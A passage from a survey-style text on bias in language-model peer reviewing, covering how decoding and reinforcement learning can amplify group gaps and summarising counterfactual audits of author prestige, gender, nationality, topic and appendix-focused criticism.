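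A simpler example shows how the decoding method can amplify bias. Suppose 60% of human reviews of group A's papers call them unoriginal, compared with 40% for group B's, and a model has learned these rates perfectly. If it samples from its probabilities, its reviews will have the same 20-point gap. If it always picks the more likely verdict, it will call every paper from group A unoriginal and none from group B, widening the gap to 100 points.

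Many systems use a setting between these extremes, called temperature. At temperature T, decoding raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, group A's figure becomes

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

and group B's becomes 0.31, a gap of about 38 points. The effect depends on where the two groups start:

| Decoding | Gap when humans call 60% of A and 40% of B unoriginal | Gap when humans call 70% of A and 60% of B unoriginal |
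|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (T = 1) | 20 points | 10 points |
| T = 0.5 | 38 points | 15 points |
| T = 0.2 | 77 points | 10 points |
| Always the likelier verdict | 100 points | 0 points |

In the right-hand column both groups are above 50%, so a model that always picks the more likely verdict calls every paper unoriginal, and the gap between the groups disappears. This doesn't show that the model is fair, any more than it would for a model that gives every paper the same high score.

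The example exaggerates the effect in one respect, because it assumes that the model's prediction depends only on a paper's group. A model that reads well will have a different probability for each paper. Decoding changes little when that probability is close to 0 or 100%, and matters most for borderline papers. Always taking the most likely next fragment, which is what a temperature of 0 does, doesn't have to remove the variation in a model's judgments. Idahl and Ahmadi used this setting, and their model's scores still varied almost as much as the human ones, with a standard deviation of 1.1 against 1.2.

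### Amplification in earlier models, and in the reward

Researchers studied this kind of amplification in image recognition well before language models wrote reviews. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label what people in photographs were doing and who was doing it. They measured bias as a share:

b(cooking, woman) = images of women cooking ÷ images of women or men cooking

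This share rose from about 66% in the training images to 84% in the model's labels for new images. Women's lead over men roughly doubled, from about 33 percentage points to 68. The average increase across all activities was only 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. For activities that were already heavily skewed, the average increase was about 7 points.

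Zhao and colleagues explain the basic cause with an example. If a model is trained only for accuracy and an image of someone cooking is unclear, its best guess is always the more common answer, a woman. It will be wrong about most of the men who cook, but there are fewer of them, so these mistakes lower its accuracy only a little. Training similarly rewards a review model for criticising a paper if the model can't determine whether the paper is original but has learned that reviewers usually criticise papers of that kind.

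They then reduced the amplification without retraining the model. They changed only how the model picked its final labels, requiring the share of women and men for each activity to stay near the share in the training data. This removed 40.5% of the amplification in the activity task and 47.5% in a related task, with almost no loss of accuracy. A good part of the amplification therefore came from how the model picked its labels, as in the example with the two groups of papers. However, the method would preserve bias inherited from the training data, because it uses the shares in that data as its target.

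With reinforcement learning, changing the decoding method may no longer help. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matches that of a randomly chosen human reviewer, and 0 otherwise. If it calls group A's papers unoriginal with probability q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards calling all of group A's papers unoriginal and, by the same reasoning, none of group B's. Once it has moved that far, plain sampling can't restore the original 20-point gap, because the model's probabilities now contain the larger gap.

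A reward for closeness to the average human score, as in ReviewRL, is less dangerous in this respect. The best answer is near the middle of the human scores, so the reward encourages copying the gap between groups but not enlarging it. Developers also usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point, as ActReview and ReviewGuard do. The penalty limits how far the model's probabilities can drift, but nobody seems to have measured how much bias it prevents in a review model.

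### The missing before-and-after comparison

Current models seem to react more strongly to an author's reputation than human reviewers do, but this is not good evidence that training amplified a human bias. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human scores rose with the standing of the authors' institutions, and they rose more steeply when a preprint had made the authors' names easy to find. The extra rise was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The same team also gave five recent models fixed manuscripts, and four of the models scored them 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as famous rather than little known. But the models were given this description, while many human reviewers may never have looked for the preprint, and those who didn't know who the author was couldn't show this bias.

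To learn how fine-tuning affects bias, researchers would have to measure the gap between groups in the same model before and after training it on reviews. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. Idahl and Ahmadi come closest, but they compared only leniency and agreement with human scores. Their Llama model gave the 400 test papers an average of 8.1 out of 10 before fine-tuning and 5.4 afterwards, which matched the human reviewers' average. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's judgments a great deal, but these results don't show whether it widened, narrowed or preserved any gap between groups.

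The comparison would not be hard to run, because both versions of the model are public. If the fine-tuned version responded more strongly to a famous university than the original did, the likely cause would be the reviews or the names left in some training papers. If the two responded equally, the bias would probably have come from earlier training. Repeating the test at several temperatures would show how much of any increase came from decoding.

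## Experiments that change only the author's identity

Researchers can test a model for bias without knowing where the bias came from. In a counterfactual audit, they submit the same paper to the model several times, changing only one attribute of its author, such as the university. A consistent difference between the scores must come from that change.

### How an audit works

The researchers start with papers that the model is unlikely to recognise, because it might otherwise judge a paper by its real authors' reputation. Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names from ten recent papers in the journal *PNAS*, but GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, could still identify who wrote six of them. They then altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

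The researchers then invent authors and add a name and a university to each copy of a paper. One copy might carry "Olivia Johnson, MIT" and another "Tariro Ndlovu, Midlands State University". The model reviews every copy in a separate conversation, so it can't compare them. The researchers compare scores only between copies of the same paper, so differences in quality between papers don't affect the result.

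This example is flawed because it changes the author's country and probable race along with the university. A model's scores can also change after any small edit to its input, even a meaningless one, so an audit needs to measure that noise, for example by comparing scores for two equally famous universities.

### Nine models and sixteen institutions

*Justice in Judgment*, by Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, covers more models than any other audit in this section. The team attributed each of 252 ICLR 2025 submissions, half of them accepted, to eight higher-ranked institutions, including MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, including Savannah State, Rostock and Lagos. Every institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 reviewed each version and scored it from 1 to 10. For every paper, the team compared all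 16 higher-ranked versions with all 16 lower-ranked ones and counted how often each group got the higher score.

They did this for two kinds of score. The hard rating is the whole number that the model outputs. The soft rating is the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each:

soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If a model assigns a 70% probability to a rating of 6 and 30% to a 7, the hard rating is 6 and the soft rating is 6.3. The team reported soft ratings for seven of the models. The table gives the results for accepted papers, with the percentage of comparisons each side won. The share columns leave out ties.

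| Model | Hard: higher-ranked / lower-ranked wins | Higher-ranked share | Soft: higher-ranked / lower-ranked wins | Higher-ranked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | 77% | – | – |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 70% | 49.8 / 29.6 | 63% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | 71% | – | – |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 72% | 65.3 / 29.8 | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 | 59% | 52.8 / 44.5 | 54% |
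| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 | 58% | 53.0 / 44.1 | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 74% | 68.6 / 26.6 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 | 56% | 52.1 / 35.4 | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 61% | 56.8 / 27.7 | 67% |

Most comparisons of hard ratings were ties, from 67% for Gemini to 97% for the larger Llama. In the rest, all nine models gave the higher rating to the higher-ranked institution more often, and the same was true for rejected papers. The table doesn't show how large the differences were. If they were all one point, Gemini's scores were on average about 0.18 points higher for the higher-ranked institutions, GPT-4o Mini's were 0.09 higher and the larger Llama's less than 0.01.

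The team matched the authors' names to each institution's country, so many of the comparisons also changed the author's name and nationality. Comparisons between American institutions avoid this problem because they all used the same two names. GPT-4o Mini scored 51 papers higher under MIT than under Savannah State, and 13 lower. QwQ scored 72 higher and 22 lower. Savannah State is a historically Black university, so race could still play a part. But DeepSeek's 8B model also scored 37 papers higher under MIT than under Texas A&M University–Kingsville, and only 19 lower.

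The same data give a measure of noise. GPT-4o Mini scored 59 papers differently depending on whether the listed affiliation was MIT or TU Munich, both in the higher-ranked group, with 30 scoring higher under MIT and 29 under TU Munich. Switching between MIT and Savannah State changed the scores of 64 papers. Changing the affiliation therefore altered a similar number of scores whether or not prestige changed, but the changes mostly favoured the more prestigious institution when there was one, instead of cancelling out.

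Some models mentioned the affiliation in their output. QwQ wrote of one submission, "The authors are from CMU, which is a good sign." Gemini wrote that an affiliation with Midlands State "may raise questions about resources and reproducibility". QwQ also wrote that it didn't recognise Dong A University as a top institution but that this "shouldn't bias the review", and then scored the paper 6. It gave the version from MIT a 7. These remarks show that the models detected the affiliation, but the team picked these examples because the scores differed. In a few other cases, QwQ mentioned a little-known university and gave that university's version the higher score.

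### Do soft ratings reveal a hidden bias?

Macharla Vasu and colleagues claim that later training hides bias without removing it. Their main example is Ministral 8B, for which the higher-ranked institution won only 4.3% of comparisons on hard ratings but 68.6% on soft ratings.

The comparison doesn't support this, because the soft ratings mostly broke ties, and the lower-ranked institutions' wins rose just as steeply, from 1.5% to 26.6%. Excluding ties, the higher-ranked institution won 74% of comparisons on hard ratings and 72% on soft ones. Its share was larger on hard ratings than on soft ones in 12 of 14 cases, counting accepted and rejected papers separately for each of the seven models.

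They also count a difference of any size as a win. Suppose a model gives one paper a soft rating of 6.32 with MIT on the first page and 6.30 with Rostock. The hard rating is 6 in both cases, so they tie. On soft ratings MIT wins, and its lead of 0.02 counts as much as a two-point lead.

Most papers got a slightly higher soft rating when they were attributed to a higher-ranked institution, so the preference isn't confined to the few papers whose whole-number score changed. This could matter to a conference that ranked papers by soft ratings.

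A better test of hidden bias would compare the average gap in soft ratings with the average gap in hard ratings. Rounding alone shouldn't shrink the average gap much if the soft ratings are spread fairly evenly between whole numbers. A preference that raises the soft rating by 0.05 points would leave the hard rating unchanged on about 95% of papers and raise it by a full point on the other 5%, so the average hard rating would also rise by 0.05. If the average gap were much smaller in hard ratings, something other than rounding would probably be hiding the preference.

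### How often the decision changes

To estimate the effect on decisions, the team set an acceptance threshold for each model, using its scores for papers without any author details. They then added an author and counted the papers that crossed the threshold. They reported the results for four models:

| Model | Accepted papers that became rejected: higher-ranked / lower-ranked author | Rejected papers that became accepted: higher-ranked / lower-ranked author |
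|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 19.0% / 23.0% | 7.1% / 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 32B | 17.5% / 23.8% | 6.3% / 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% / 7.9% | 21.4% / 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% / 17.5% | 16.7% / 10.3% |

Many of these flips have little to do with prestige. QwQ moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the threshold when the author came from a higher-ranked institution and 17.5% when the author came from a lower-ranked one. With the DeepSeek models, adding any author seems to have hurt more papers than it helped. The effect of prestige is the difference between the higher-ranked and lower-ranked figures in each pair, which ranges from 2.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with groups of 126 papers, half of the sample, so each difference is three to nine papers.

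The effects would probably be smaller for the other five models. The hard ratings of the four in the table changed most often, while the two Llamas and Ministral rarely changed a score.

The acceptance threshold is also a problem. ICLR 2025 accepted 31.7% of its submissions, and according to the appendix the team set the threshold at the 31.7th percentile of each model's scores. That threshold would accept about 68% of papers, because only 31.7% score below it. To accept 31.7%, the team would need the 68.3rd percentile. This may be only a slip in the appendix's wording, but whole-number scores make any such threshold crude. If a third of the papers score exactly 7, accepting those with "at least 7" lets in far more than requiring "more than 7".

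Both groups of institutions faced the same threshold, so the direction of the difference between them is still informative. Its size depends on how many papers are near the threshold, and the percentages are not a forecast for a real conference.

### Ten papers and 402,500 answers

Howell and colleagues tested fewer papers and universities but repeated each test many times. They combined ten *PNAS* papers with the invented names and four universities (two famous, two little-known) from their CV experiment. GPT-4o-mini answered each of five prompts 50 times for every combination. As an editor, it scored the paper's quality from 1 to 100 and decided whether to reject it without review. As a specialist reviewer, it gave another quality score, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject the paper. The model gave 402,500 answers in total, including 2,500 about papers shown without an author.

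The editor rated the quality of papers attributed to little-known universities 1.0% lower, and the reviewer rated it 0.6% lower. For a paper that would otherwise score 80, that is a loss of 0.8 and 0.5 points. The editor's penalty remained statistically significant in the physical, biological and social sciences after correction for the large number of tests. The reviewer's penalty remained significant only in the physical sciences.

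The effect on rejection is much less certain. The reviewer recommended rejecting 6.7% of papers overall, and the rate was half a percentage point higher for the little-known universities. This difference barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and Howell and colleagues don't consider it robust. It also seems to come almost entirely from the three biology papers. The estimates for the physical and social sciences are almost exactly zero, with tiny margins of error, which suggests that the model hardly ever rejected those papers.

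The abstract of the paper's first version, from September 2025, described a "significantly higher risk of rejection" for papers from little-known universities and only modest differences in quality scores. The August 2026 version reverses the emphasis, presenting the quality penalty as robust and the rejection effect as fragile. The editor's quality penalty also shrank, from about 1.6% to 1.0%.

Repeating a prompt 50 times shows precisely how GPT-4o-mini treats these ten papers and four universities, but not how it treats other papers or universities. With only two universities in each group, the results could partly reflect something peculiar to one of them. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker papers near the borderline. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it because all ten papers had already passed review at a leading journal.

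Papers seemed to do better with any author listed than with none. The model recommended rejecting 8.2% of papers without an author line, a higher rate than even papers from little-known universities received. Blank similarly found that human referees were more critical when they couldn't see names. However, the 8.2% comes from only 500 answers, or about 41 rejections.

### Seniority, publication records and fame

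*Justice in Judgment* also tested seniority as a status cue. It kept the name and institution fixed and described the author as either a senior researcher who leads a group or an undergraduate. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored the senior researcher's version higher for 40 to 48% of papers and the undergraduate's version higher for 2 to 6%. The larger Llama's scores again hardly changed.

An author's publication record had an even more one-sided effect. GPT-4o Mini scored 35 to 52% of papers higher when the author had 100 publications in top venues than when the author had none, and it almost never did the reverse. But this cue is unnaturally strong, because manuscripts don't normally list how many top publications an author has, and a real author wouldn't report having none. The result matters most for review systems that search the web and might find an author's profile.

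In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) had four older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score abstracts from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and quantitative biology. The models scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. For the first two experiments, they added an invented CV, either impressive or unimpressive, to 500 abstracts. For the third, they attributed 1,000 abstracts to well-known researchers in the same field.

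The weak CVs had the most consistent effect, lowering scores in most models. Famous names raised scores, but somewhat less consistently, and strong CVs had the least effect. One reason may be that many abstracts already had the top score of 5 on several criteria, so those scores could not rise.

To get around this, Sajeva and Merialdo based their detailed analysis on the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts when looking for increases and the highest-scoring tenth when looking for decreases. But abstracts end up in the lowest tenth partly because the exact wording of the prompt happened to lower their scores. Almost any change to the prompt will then tend to raise those scores and, for the same reason, lower scores in the highest tenth, and Sajeva and Merialdo count these same changes as bias. Adding an average CV or an unknown name would have shown how much scores move from this effect alone.

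The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected overall. Sajeva and Merialdo suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they contain more information about authors and institutions. This is only a guess, because the study tested just four models from three companies. It also doesn't fit the results for the two Llama 3.1 models, since the larger one changed its scores less often.

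Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied how models evaluate more than 1,000 economics papers. According to the summary in *Justice in Judgment*, the models favoured prominent male economists and authors from elite institutions. Comparing prominent men with unknown authors can't by itself show whether the models responded to fame or gender.

### Gender and race

The results for gender are smaller and less consistent than those for prestige. Macharla Vasu and colleagues gave papers men's and women's names while keeping the institution fixed, first at MIT and then at the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. For accepted papers attributed to Gondar, Mistral Small gave the woman the higher score in 10.1% of comparisons and the man in 5.1%. GPT-4o Mini also tended to score women higher in most conditions. Gemini favoured men, mainly on rejected papers attributed to Gondar, where the man scored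 higher in 19.0% of comparisons and the woman in 13.3%. On accepted papers attributed to Gondar, it favoured men and women equally often.

Howell and colleagues found average gender and race effects of 0.3% or less. The editor's quality scores were 0.2% lower for women and for Black authors, and the reviewer's were 0.3% lower for Black authors. Neither group had a significantly higher rejection rate overall.

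Gender did seem to matter differently depending on the university. At the little-known universities, the reviewer rejected women's papers 0.6 percentage points more often than men's. At Harvard and Stanford, it rejected women's papers 1.0 point less often. Neither figure is statistically significant on its own after correction, but the difference between them is:

0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6 percentage points (p = 0.013 after correction)

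The quality scores show the same pattern, with a difference of 0.6%. This suggests that the gap between women and men was less favourable to women at little-known universities than at famous ones, but it does not prove that women at little-known universities were penalised. The rejection result also has the same weakness as the others, since nearly all the rejections seem to have been of three papers.

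### Nationality and the newest models

Few audits isolate nationality. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) changed the stated source of a text and found lower ratings when the source was Chinese, according to *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026). In October 2026, Popov tested much newer models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon) for a similar bias.

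Popov used four short texts he had written, including an exam answer and a piece about junior chess in Wales. He asked each model to rate the writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename in the prompt, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model rated every combination of text and filename 152 times. On average, Claude and Gemini rated the texts 0.05 points lower with Chen in the filename than with Sergey, and GPT rated them the same with either name.

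These small averages hide larger differences between texts. Gemini rated the exam answer 0.24 points higher when it was attributed to Chen, but rated a book extract 0.35 points lower. Claude also favoured Chen on the exam answer and Sergey on two of the other texts. The averages over 152 ratings are too precise for ordinary noise to explain these differences. The effect of a name seems to depend on the text, perhaps because a model associates certain names with certain subjects. An audit that reports only an average could therefore find no bias even if the author's name changed the scores of many papers.

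The experiment is a limited guide to peer review because the texts weren't research papers, the models judged only the writing, and a filename is a less noticeable cue than an author line. In an additional test, Popov found that the effect of a label changed when a model opened an uploaded file instead of reading the text in the prompt. A conference that wants to know whether its system is biased would have to test that system, because results from a different set-up may not carry over.

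Nobody seems to have published an audit of university prestige on full papers with models as new as these. The closest evidence is from *Who Pays for Open Review?*, where most of the recent models favoured authors described as famous, so it isn't clear that the problem has gone away in newer models. But the percentages for GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 shouldn't be applied to current models, particularly since the nine models in *Justice in Judgment* differed so much from one another.

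### Audits that find little or nothing

An early audit by von Wedel and colleagues (2024) found that affiliation had only a small effect. They combined 30 medical abstracts with 30 affiliations and asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject each one. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between higher-ranked and lower-ranked affiliations, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

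In their own test, Shen and colleagues gave five open models 200 published papers about organ transplantation and asked them to guess which quarter of a journal ranking each paper's journal was in. The papers listed either no affiliation, the National Institutes of Health, which topped a citation ranking, or the Walter Reed Army Institute, which came last. Affiliation had no statistically significant effect on any model's guesses. The effect on Qwen 2.5 came close to significance (p = 0.054), but its guesses didn't consistently favour the more prestigious affiliation.

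This test might have missed a real bias for several reasons. The models guessed the right quarter for only 25 to 35% of papers, when random guessing would give 25%, and they mostly chose the middle two. Walter Reed is a well-known military medical institute, so a model may not treat it as low-status. The statistical test also did not account for the same papers appearing under all three conditions. Comparing each paper with itself across conditions would have picked up smaller changes.

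Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, used a better design. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 with no authors listed, with authors from highly ranked institutions, and with authors from invented institutions that sounded small. Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers to test whether the models checked papers from highly ranked institutions less carefully. The odds of finding an error were about the same in all three conditions.

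The average scores hardly moved either:

| Model | No author | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

Alharbi concludes that author identity had no effect, but these models gave almost every paper a similar score. When they read the text without figures, both gave every group of papers, from clear rejections to clear acceptances, an average score between 7.0 and 7.2. Human reviewers' averages for the same groups ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. A gap of 0.05 points is tiny on a ten-point scale, but for Pixtral it is about a quarter of the difference between the best and worst groups. The invented institutions also limit the study, as Alharbi acknowledges, because they test how a model treats an unfamiliar name, not how it treats a real university with a poor reputation.

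These results count against the idea that every model strongly favours famous universities. The Llama models in *Justice in Judgment* also changed few scores. But a model that barely responds to quality will show small gaps too, so an audit should also report how well the model separates good papers from bad ones.

### Is prestige useful information?

A defender of the models could argue that using prestige is reasonable. Reading a paper gives an imperfect idea of its quality, and a reviewer can't usually check whether the authors ran their experiments carefully. If papers from well-known universities are better on average, the affiliation helps to fill the gap. In the simplest statistical model, the best estimate of a paper's quality is

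estimate = w × (what the text suggests) + (1 − w) × (average for papers from that group)

The weight w is closer to 1 when the text is easier to judge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that w is 0.8, that papers from well-known universities average 6.0 and others average 5.5, and that one paper would score 5.8 on its text alone. The best estimate is 5.84 if the paper comes from a well-known university and 5.74 if it doesn't. On this view, sound reasoning would produce a gap of 0.1 between identical texts.

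Howell and colleagues reply that in their audit the content was identical, so the affiliation carried no information about the work. They also consider a version of the argument based on scarce space, in which an editor turns down a paper because a better one will probably arrive from a famous laboratory. Their model judged each paper by itself, with no limit on how many it could accept, so scarce space can't explain the lower quality scores.

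The reply about identical content is only partly convincing, because the model wasn't told that the researchers had assigned the universities at random. Relying on prestige is useless in such an experiment but could still improve accuracy on real submissions. The audits show that the models respond to prestige itself, but they can't show whether this makes their judgments of real papers more or less accurate.

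A better objection is that, in the example, a good paper from a little-known university loses 0.1 points because of other people's papers, and its authors can do nothing about it. Another is that a review is supposed to assess the submission. An editor who thinks an author's record matters can look it up and weigh it openly, but can't easily remove it from a score that already includes it.

Using prestige in every review also counts it too many times. If three reviewers each produce a gap of 0.1, their average score still has a gap of 0.1. But three independent readings give more information about the text than one, so the group average should get less weight. In the example, the best estimate from all three readings would have a gap of only about 0.04.

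The argument also works only if the model accurately estimates how much better papers from famous universities are. It may not, since the relationship between prestige and tenure was backwards in the synthetic CVs. At Cosyne, seeing names didn't help human reviewers choose better papers. Cosyne is only one conference, but the defence needs this kind of evidence, and nobody has produced it for a language model. Another useful test would compare a model's reviews of abstracts with its reviews of full papers. If the model uses prestige only to make up for missing information, it should rely on prestige less when it has the full text.

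### No human reviewers to compare with

These audits can show that a model is biased but not that it amplifies a human bias, because none of them had people judge the same altered papers. Howell and colleagues say they can't tell whether their model amplifies, copies or weakens the human bias. Existing ICLR scores can't provide this comparison, because the reviewers weren't shown the authors' names.

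Rough comparisons between the models and human reviewers give conflicting results. Shen and colleagues compare the 1.7-point difference for GPT-3.5 with an earlier figure of 12.5 points for human reviewers, which would make the model far less biased. The advantage of a top university at WSDM was also larger than the effect of prestige on decisions in *Justice in Judgment*. But Nielsen and colleagues found that affiliation had almost no effect on how scientists rated abstracts, and most of the models look more biased by comparison. None of these comparisons is reliable, because the studies used different papers, cues and scoring.

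A person can't review the same paper twice without remembering it, so a matched experiment with human reviewers would need a separate group for each version. Huber and colleagues needed hundreds of reviewers for a single paper, whereas a model can review every version in minutes.

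## Experiments on content and style: biases that remain when names are hidden

A model can still react to a paper's topic, tone or layout when the authors' names are hidden. Some of these reactions resemble human reviewers' preferences, so the model could have learned them from reviews. Others are rare or absent in human reviews, so developers can't remove them by cleaning the training reviews. They would have to look for the cause elsewhere, such as in preference training, the reward or how the model handles long documents.

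### Biases that human reviewers have too

Models score some topics and methods higher than others, and so do experts. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models grade 73,489 published articles from 15 health and life science journals on a scale from 1 to 4, then compared the words in the titles and abstracts of the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves. With GPT-OSS-120B, the newer model, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring articles and 3.2% of the lower-scoring ones, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% and 5.3%, respectively. Articles about patients, hospitals and students also tended to score low.

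Thelwall cites an earlier analysis of 122,331 articles that experts graded for Britain's 2021 national research assessment. Education and qualitative research seemed to get lower scores. People and models may both be biased against unfashionable methods, but the survey studies may also have been weaker on average, and neither analysis had a separate measure of quality. A disagreement between the two models is firmer evidence of bias. Gemma 3 27B gave machine learning research relatively higher scores than GPT-OSS did, so at least one of them scores papers too high or too low because of their topic.

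Models don't seem to share every human bias. Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from an experiment in which people rated the same abstracts lower when the English looked non-native. They also cite records from the medical journal *Stroke*, which accepted submissions from non-English-speaking countries at lower rates even after adjustment for other differences. In their own rewriting experiment, none of the six models significantly preferred the native-English version of a paper. Across the models, that version scored higher 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native version did.

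To check that the test could detect a bias, they also told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. The native version then won 2.2 to 6.8 times as often, so the models could detect the difference but normally gave it little weight. However, the rewritten papers contained no grammatical mistakes, and papers with obvious errors might fare worse.

### Biases that look new

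Human reviewers often criticise a paper because its idea isn't new, but models rarely do. In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, review 676 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. They took the human criticisms from the meta-reviews and added details from the individual reviews. Another model, o3-mini, then sorted every criticism by the aspect of the paper it addressed, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 327 points.

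The researchers compared models with experts using the F1 score. It is 1 if a model and the experts raise an aspect on exactly the same papers, and 0 if they never raise it on the same paper. For criticism of soundness, three models examined in detail all scored 0.95. For criticism of novelty, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini scored 0.12 and Llama 405B scored 0.01. The models did praise novelty, and they agreed with the experts more on this praise (0.66) than on the criticism.

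The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks because nearly every review questions the soundness of something, so a model can match the experts on this while criticising the wrong experiment. The low figures for novelty are more informative, but they may reflect missing information more than a preference. The models received only the paper, and nobody can tell whether an idea is new without knowing the earlier work. If so, a literature search might help more than different training data.

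Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found a similar pattern in a later model when they compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The human reviewers emphasised novelty and clear presentation more, while the model emphasised empirical rigour and technical implementation more. Fichtl and colleagues found that human reviewers more often asked for clarification, while models more often asked for additional experiments or analyses. Soundness and novelty are both part of a paper's merit, so this is a difference in weighting and not favouritism in the strict sense. It still gives a thorough but incremental paper an advantage over an original one with few experiments, and laboratories with plenty of computing power can more easily run the extra experiments that models request.

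#### Criticism from the appendix

The newest models also take many of their criticisms from appendices. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) review 800 recent conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. The papers carried no names, and the models couldn't search the web. Each model identified where in the paper its criticisms came from. At almost every conference, about half or more of each model's criticisms came at least partly from the appendix.

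Ghosh and colleagues based the human comparison on one review of each of 800 papers from ICLR 2021–2024, before AI help was common. The model figures in the table are for ICLR 2027.

| | Human reviewers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Criticisms that draw on the appendix | 8.4% | 62.0% |
| Criticisms that draw on the appendix alone | 4.4% | 14.2% |
| *Subject of the criticisms that draw on the appendix:* | | |
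| Methodology | 35.7% | 54.0% |
| Results and analysis | 20.0% | 38.8% |
| Presentation | 32.2% | 2.1% |
| Core idea | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The first row shows a sevenfold difference, but the difference is only about threefold for criticisms that draw on the appendix alone. Most of the models' appendix criticisms also involve the main text, and many point out a mismatch between the two. Pointing out a mismatch can be useful, but Ghosh and colleagues didn't check how many of the criticisms were correct. They describe the human criticisms as closer to the paper's core idea, but their categories show almost no difference in this respect. The clearest contrast is in criticisms of presentation. Human reviewers object when authors move essential material into the appendix, and models almost never do.

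The human sample included papers with appendices as short as ten pages, but this explains little of the difference. If a reviewer found faults evenly across a paper with nine pages of main text, 53% of the criticisms would come from the appendix with a ten-page appendix, and 63% with a 15-page one. Human reviewers clearly don't spread their attention this evenly. The models' figure is close to these percentages, which fits Ghosh and colleagues' explanation that models give every part of a paper about the same weight.

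The models probably didn't learn this focus on the appendix from human reviews, where for years only 6 to 10% of criticisms came from it. GPT-5, an earlier model, drew less than 30% of its criticisms from the appendix, compared with 60 to 70% for the two newer GPT models. A more likely cause is something in the newer models' training or their ability to handle long documents. It isn't yet clear whether the focus on the appendix makes reviews unfair to particular papers, because the study didn't examine scores and included no papers with short appendices.

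Human reviews have begun to change in the same direction. The share of criticisms that draw on the appendix rose to 11.3% for ICLR 2026 and 27.6% for ICLR 2027. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers are copying points from the new models, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. If they are right, a model trained on the 2027 reviews would learn a preference that came from earlier models, and comparing its reviews with the 2027 ones would make that preference look human.

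#### Limitations and critical research

Models may also overemphasise the limitations that authors disclose. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence of this, including that models repeat those limitations more often than human reviewers do. An honest limitations section could therefore lower a paper's score more with a model reviewer than with a human one. But a model may repeat a limitation without lowering the score for it. To measure a penalty, researchers would have to review the same papers with and without the limitations section.

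Li and colleagues tested a related bias, against papers whose main purpose is to expose a problem, such as fairness audits and studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). They paired each of these critical papers with one that proposed a new method and had received the same score from human reviewers. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored the critical papers 0.48 points lower, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.31 points lower. Because the human scores within each pair were equal, these gaps are also the disparity differences.

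This is one of the few direct comparisons with human judgment, but it may overstate the gap. Li and colleagues first noticed the pattern among papers that kept getting low scores in a simulation. If they used the same papers for the matched test, they had partly selected them for low scores. Revising the papers in response to the models' criticisms didn't reliably raise their scores. After five revisions, GPT-5.5's average score had fallen from 5.00 to 4.75.

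The cause may be tone more than topic. Human-written papers with more negative keywords in the abstract got lower scores, while model-written papers, which kept a positive tone throughout, got higher scores when they had more of these keywords. Li and colleagues suggest that preference training, which rewards positive answers, may be responsible. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, removing unfair human reviews from the fine-tuning data wouldn't solve the problem.

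#### Papers written by models

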